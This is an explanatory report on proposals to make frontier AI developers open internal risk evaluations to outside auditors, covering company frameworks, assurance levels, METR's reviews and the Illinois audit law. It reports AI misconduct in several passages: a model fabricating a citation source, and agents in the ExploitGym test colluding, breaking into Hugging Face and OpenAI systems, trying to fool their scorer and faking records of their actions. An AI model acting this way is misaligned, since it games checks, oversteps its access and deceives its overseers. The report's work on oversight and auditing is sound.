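# Mandatory disclosure of internal AI risk evaluations to independent auditors: proposals, precedents and obstacles

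## What are internal risk evaluations, and who could be made to see them?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. An internal risk evaluation consists of these tests, the developer's tests of its own safeguards, and its staff's written assessment of risk based on both. Developers publish part of this material and keep the rest private. Some laws and bills would require them to disclose more of it to an independent auditor (an outside body with no financial stake in the developer beyond its fee), a government regulator or the public.

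The US laws usually cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They concern catastrophic risk, roughly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause mass casualties or about a billion dollars of damage. Companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff who have assessed a model against the company's threshold may therefore not have assessed it against the legal one.

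### What a risk file contains

"Risk file" is shorthand for documents that developers call by different names. The companies' published frameworks give a fair idea of what these documents contain.

Dangerous-capability tests make up the first part. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and defines two levels of concern in each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. Staff run automated tests on every covered model and compare the scores with warning levels they set beforehand. If the results leave doubt, they can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help. They test a variant of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can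 do. Even then, OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users keep finding better ways to draw them out. An outsider therefore learns little from a score without knowing the model version, the tools and the effort behind it.

Safeguard tests come next. OpenAI's Safeguards Report lists the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, the controls against each, the evidence that those controls work, the remaining risk and the known limits of the information. It covers both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own.

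A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act outside its instructions during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites growing risks from more capable systems, after the company's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Yet companies assess internal use less consistently than released products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and EU law in mind, covers released models but only "in some cases" models used internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds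 than any it has already analysed publicly, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that threshold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that external checks still largely leave out internal use before release.

Incident records belong in the file too. In September 2026, OpenAI described six previously unreported cases, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one case from October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed for a citation test uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service, then tried to cite that file as its source. The public learned about it some eleven months later.

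The last part is the paperwork used to decide, from the results, whether to train, use or release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the two approvers receive it with colleagues' criticisms.

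OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that a model named Astra had met the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported that the framework was under revision. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal papers could check which version of the rules staff applied to Astra and how well they thought those rules fit.

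### The published summary

Outsiders normally get a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of system cards as uneven. The developer decides what to include. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasoning for a major release, but the framework allows it to redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety.

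Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of every redaction in its public Risk Reports. Under its policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets this definition.

An accurate summary can still mislead. In an invented example, a developer tests whether its model can solve laboratory problems involving dangerous viruses, and sets the warning level at 60 correct answers out of 100. The developer reports in its system card that the model scored 54 and that the company approved release after a safety review. Both statements are true, but according to the internal file, staff ran the test six weeks before release, on an earlier version of the model and without a search tool. When an engineer later tried the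 final version with search switched on, it scored 66, and she recommended a full retest. Her manager replied that one informal run proved little and that the release date stood.

The manager may have been right, but someone who has only the card can't judge, because it contains no sign of the disagreement.

### Auditor, regulator, public

A private auditor with access to this file could compare the two runs, interview the engineer and ask for a third run. It could then publish its conclusion without the virus questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) base their proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* on this arrangement, and add that an auditor with several clients can compare developers and spread good practice among them. But a private auditor can't stop a release, and it may want the developer to hire it again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from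 killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, describes evaluators who worry that they won't be let back in.

A regulator can compel answers where the law gives it that power, and can fine a company or order changes. Its weak point is expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to keep up with the industry, so they favour private auditors under public supervision. But they also report some evidence that governments can do this work, since British and American state testing bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

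The public includes customers, investors, insurers, journalists and independent researchers, who can refuse to buy, withdraw money, campaign for new rules or spot an error that a hired reviewer missed. It also includes anyone who wants to misuse the model, so the public version of an evaluation will always be the least detailed.

A law could require disclosure to more than one recipient. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while outsiders would receive a summary or redacted version. In the invented case, the auditor would see both scores, and the regulator would learn that nobody had fully tested the final version. The public might read only that the auditor could not confirm the company's claim, but customers would still learn more from that than from the system card.

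### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use "audit" loosely for three different jobs. Testing, or evaluating, a model means measuring what it can do. In the invented case, outside testers would run the virus questions again with search switched on. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed the law's requirements or its own framework. If the framework only requires staff to run the test before release, the company passes. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk. A reviewer would ask whether an old version without search was a sound basis for the decision. The company could therefore pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment.

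Anthropic's policy separates checks of procedure from reviews of substance. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, "not substantive outcomes". A separate external review of the Risk Report covers the strength of the reasoning, the reviewer's disagreements and the reasonableness of the redactions. Anthropic commits to this review when a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It must also arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, asks for one, though that review may stay private or cover only part of the report. Anthropic says it will work towards wider use of external review beyond these cases. It calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations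 or procedures for it.

Adequacy is harder to judge because reviewers have no agreed standard. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus in the field and warn that some new safety practices may even undermine established methods of risk management. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, of the technical systems around it (access controls, monitoring) and of governance (who may halt a release). Findings about the model cost the most to obtain and go out of date fastest, while those about governance cost the least and last longest. A legislature that wants affordable audits will therefore be tempted to have auditors check procedures, which reveals the least about whether a particular model is dangerous. This choice of what to audit arises for any statute, including the audit duty in Illinois. It is separate from how much an auditor may take on trust, which Brundage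 and colleagues grade with four "AI Assurance Levels".

### The argument for a legal duty

The argument for disclosure starts from the fact that only the developer sees the failed runs, the training records and the internal disagreements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. To help create a common measure, OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The figures came from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them, so they have little value as evidence. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

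The company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell also hopes to sell it, so it gains from a reassuring result. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even an honest manager with a release date to meet has an incentive to find the results of an informal test unconvincing.

The developer also controls what is published. It writes the system card, and when it voluntarily invites outside reviewers, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a report shows no problems because none were found or because they were left out.

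Some careful companies may volunteer for audits to win customers. But Brundage and colleagues argue that careless companies can make similar claims more cheaply than careful ones, which pay for their precautions, and that voluntary audits would miss the industry's weakest members. These concerns underlie the call for a duty that applies to every company.

Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. Unequal knowledge, commercial interest and control over publication are good reasons to discount an unaudited claim, but they do not show that an auditor would catch what the developer missed or played down. The government tests are encouraging on that point, though they examined models more than company files. The need for wide participation does not by itself justify a statute either. The next steps that Brundage and colleagues list rely on accreditation, insurance and government purchasing,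 with no general requirement to submit to audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work from a mandate. Support from a developer is perhaps stronger evidence, and Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. But a company that already writes such arguments would find the rule easier to comply with than its rivals would.

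### The argument against

Opponents can object that model audits are expensive and slow. Audits require scarce specialists and repeated tests, and they can delay a release. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a three-month audit would finish shortly before the next release. Brundage and colleagues concede that some of the cost is permanent and that it rises with the level of assurance.

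Leaks are a second worry. The technical records that make an audit convincing are also the ones a rival or thief would most want, and each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues examine a partial alternative, an internal audit team that reports to the company's board. Such a team keeps sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders have less reason to trust its independence.

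The objection about candour is more fundamental, because it suggests that a mandate could make the disclosed records less informative. An engineer who expects a regulator to read her memo may write a blander one, or might mention the score of 66 to a colleague but never record it. Direct evidence for this is thin. The nearest support comes from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess risks only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. His point concerns effort more than frankness. Anthropic's policy of sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees suggests that risk analysts can write for a fairly wide readership, though colleagues are friendlier readers than a regulator.

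Bauer-Kahan fears the opposite failure, that companies will test for show, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Much would depend on how the law is worded. If it demanded only the memos a company kept, it would reward companies for writing less down. If it also required staff to log every test run, including informal ones, the engineer's 66 would be on record whether or not she chose to write about it.

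## What do outside reviewers see now, without a legal duty?

Developers already let some outsiders test their models, read parts of the risk file or work in their offices. The agreements that allow this differ in what a reviewer may see, for how long, and who decides what the public reads afterwards. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 offer a way to compare these agreements. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and the level rises as the auditor checks more evidence directly and relies less on the company's word.

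### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time | Access | What an auditor can find | What can still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
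| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety arguments; decision records; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any process, decision or relevant member of staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
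| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need research, for instance on how to prove what a company's chips have computed. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about a million dollars or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million a year.

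In the invented virus-test case, an AAL-1 auditor who tried the final model with a search tool might also get a score of 66, but could not know that a manager had already seen that number and decided against a retest. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for decision records and interview people from several teams, and would have a fair chance of finding the exchange, but could still miss an informal run outside its sample.

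Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. An auditor may confirm that the main product is well controlled while nobody examines a riskier internal model with wider permissions.

### Tests of the model

The most established form of outside review is testing the model before or soon after release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people and undermine oversight, plan laboratory work, or attack computer systems. The teams apply their own methods, so their results are more informative than a rerun of OpenAI's tests.

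Government institutes work on similar terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. In one joint project, CAISI staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but an attack that combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent could reach in that session.

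That is a serious finding, and OpenAI chose to publish it. But these arrangements correspond roughly to AAL-1, and a tester who finds a flaw in a product learns little about how the company decided the product was ready.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had deeper access to Anthropic's internal material. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model covertly works against the people who run it. Its reviewers followed up on the report's arguments and obtained more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR revised its review. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

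Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report, this time on its model Claude Opus 4.6, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two successive versions and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Readers of the public version could not have confirmed this themselves, because only someone with both texts can tell whether the missing passages would change the assessment.

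In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on additional non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this central claim. METR was assessing the adequacy of the argument and did not assert that the risk was high.

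The published criticism is good evidence that a voluntary reviewer can do more than approve, but METR had no power to make Anthropic change anything in response.

The document access in these reviews extends into AAL-2, which includes access to unredacted safety arguments. But the reviews fall short of AAL-2 in how they gathered evidence. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has collected itself, while METR describes working from material and answers that Anthropic supplied.

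METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the review. Outside reviews have mostly not covered these risks. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had allowed.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to a different kind of review, an after-the-fact investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and some then broke into Hugging Face.

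OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine what had happened: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

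Those limits excluded much of what a regulator might ask. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, although OpenAI had disclosed both.

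Before the investigation, METR published its view of what a thorough one would require. According to The Decoder's summary, researchers would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data and had to ask for each dataset.

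The way OpenAI selected the data affected what the investigators found. The visit was planned for two days. For this visit and a second one, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search for the message board. With the larger set, they discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and judged from the results that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

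This check shows the value of independent review, because the team could use a separate record to test OpenAI's assurance that the data was nearly complete, instead of having to accept it. But after the first visit, the team could return only if OpenAI agreed.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had faked some records of their own actions, always on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so neither report confirms the other.

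Even with access, the investigators had too much text to read unaided, a problem that a legal right of access would not have solved. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free credits for this, though METR took no fee. The AI assistants made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and Wijk and colleagues expect that others remain.

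OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. In return, the investigators put a statement at the top of the report saying that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone.

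Access to raw records and interviews corresponds to AAL-2, but six days is much less than the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1. The review supports fairly firm conclusions about one incident but very limited ones about OpenAI as a whole.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". People in the field call such reviewers embedded evaluators because they work inside the company.

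Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It also reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that breaks it faces no penalty under its terms, but risks embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House.

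### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, before it had announced any embedded evaluators. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang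 wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that the IT department had failed to withdraw the access she had once had for work.

OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in its firing of the three researchers. In a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

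Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI treats the details as a private employment matter, Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and METR declined to comment. The three warned that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues. That is plausible, but it rests on their word.

The case matters for voluntary review whichever account is correct. An employee who answers an evaluator's question has to know which information is off limits. When only the company's policies set those limits, the company also decides whether the employee has broken them, so a cautious employee will probably say less than the policies permit.

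### What the contracts allow

Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. OpenAI did sign with METR, but Anthropic acted first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

The terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted considerable control over this, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The terms, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, give six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.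 Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden material.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and said in October that it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

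OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish results.

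These terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR's own proposal for such work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) sets out these limits and concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but most of the article's evidence comes from the announcements.

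Only two of the four outside reviewers seem able to talk to OpenAI employees at all, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

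Four months would meet AAL-2's time requirement. The restrictions on access to staff are harder to square with AAL-2, because an auditor at that level assumes that the parts it samples are representative of the rest, and that assumption is weak if the company picks the interviewees. METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 and may exceed it in places, because METR has access to internal systems. It is still below AAL-3, which lets an auditor examine any system or decision.

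OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. If he is right, OpenAI's commitments under the accord are less than what it had already promised publicly.

### Access by consent

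The practical case for outside access is stronger than it was at the start of 2026. OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems. Developers and reviewers also found a workable way to handle secrets, in which a reviewer who cannot publish a passage can still tell readers whether its removal affects the conclusions. These examples make it harder for other developers to argue that such access is impossible.

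The need for the developer's consent still shapes each review. The developer chooses the reviewer, agrees the questions and can decline to renew the arrangement, and this influences even unpaid reviewers. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Their first-hand account supports Bauer-Kahan's remark about evaluators who fear that they won't be let back in, even though OpenAI had treated them generously. Reviewers with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about this.

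## What must developers hand over under US state law?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to open internal files to an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Developers must hire an auditor every year but may choose a different one each time, so no auditor is guaranteed access the following year. California and New York have similar disclosure laws but do not require an audit.

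### Companies and dates

The Act uses the common threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Only "large frontier developers" need an auditor. These are developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each model they release and report serious incidents. A start-up could therefore train a very capable model with investors' money and not need an auditor until the year after its revenue passed that level.

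The Act's definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold for mass casualties at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. In the invented virus-test case, the developer might argue that some of the model's correct answers were only textbook knowledge.

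The duties start in two stages, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Most apply from 1 January 2027, including reports on released models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details, which contains no information about risk. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and retain an auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to find an auditor.

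The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have little compliance to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### The auditor's access

The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. As written, this is broader than METR's access at Anthropic, because the Act lists no exceptions for legally privileged information or the model's architecture. A developer would probably still claim privilege.

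The clause is vaguer than METR's terms in other ways. It does not mention interviews with staff, and it is unclear whether "materials" include the model itself, which the auditor would need to run its own tests. The Act also does not name anyone to settle disputes over what is reasonably necessary. In the virus-test case, the auditor could ask for all records of the test and would have a good chance of finding the engineer's score of 66, because she and her manager discussed it in writing. If they had only talked, the auditor would have needed an interview, which the developer might refuse.

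Staff also need to know whether they can speak freely, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed. The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list auditors. A separate amendment to Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith, without specifying to whom, so it may cover disclosures to an auditor. Neither provision clearly protects an engineer who tells an auditor about a poor test that broke no rule.

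The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act mentions on-premises review, confidentiality requirements, and restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials. It also allows other measures and sets no explicit limit on such restrictions. A company could have auditors read its test logs in a locked room without notebooks, which could protect secrets at the expense of the audit. But the auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so readers may learn that it worked under severe restrictions.

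The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors; two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address who may do audits. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the field has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI.

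The right to unredacted documents resembles the access expected at AAL-2. But the Act does not require the staff interviews or months of work also expected at that level, so a developer could comply with a much shallower audit.

### Compliance without adequacy

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on released models, the internal-use summaries and the audit itself. The framework must describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. An auditor can check that this review took place as described, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

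Compliance therefore depends heavily on how the developer words its framework. The company in the virus-test case complies if it promised only to run the test before release, but not if it promised to test the final version with every tool users would have. Under the second promise, the auditor would have to describe any material deviation, explain the company's reasons and include any recommendations for improvement.

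The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and internal use. The Act sets almost no minimum standard for what a developer promises on each subject, but it penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but warns that several developers already make commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

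A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An auditor might then find full compliance with a weaker framework, though outsiders could see that it had changed.

Section 10 gives the auditor some room to examine substance. It bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor should compare what the company published with its internal file. A system card that reported the score of 54 and omitted the 66 would need close attention, though the company could argue in its defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the power of the senior staff in charge of them. The auditor could therefore criticise a system that lets one manager dismiss a worrying result, even if the framework allows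 it.

The report must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them. The lead auditor must sign it.

### Redacted reports

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency that administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

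State officials may therefore see no more of the report than the public does. They can request access, but the clause granting this right lets the developer keep its redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected the state to obtain them in some cases. A developer might hand them over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit through discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to produce documents. But an official who only suspects that a redaction hides a serious failing has no clear power under the Act to demand the unredacted text.

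The auditor has no formal say in the redactions. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR question a redaction publicly, but an Illinois auditor could do so only if the developer's confidentiality requirements allowed it. The next year's auditor may provide a check. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, and the next auditor has a right to unredacted versions of published materials. Because Section 10 includes the rules on redaction, that auditor could compare the two versions and report improper cuts. The state would receive this finding about a year late, in a report that is also redacted.

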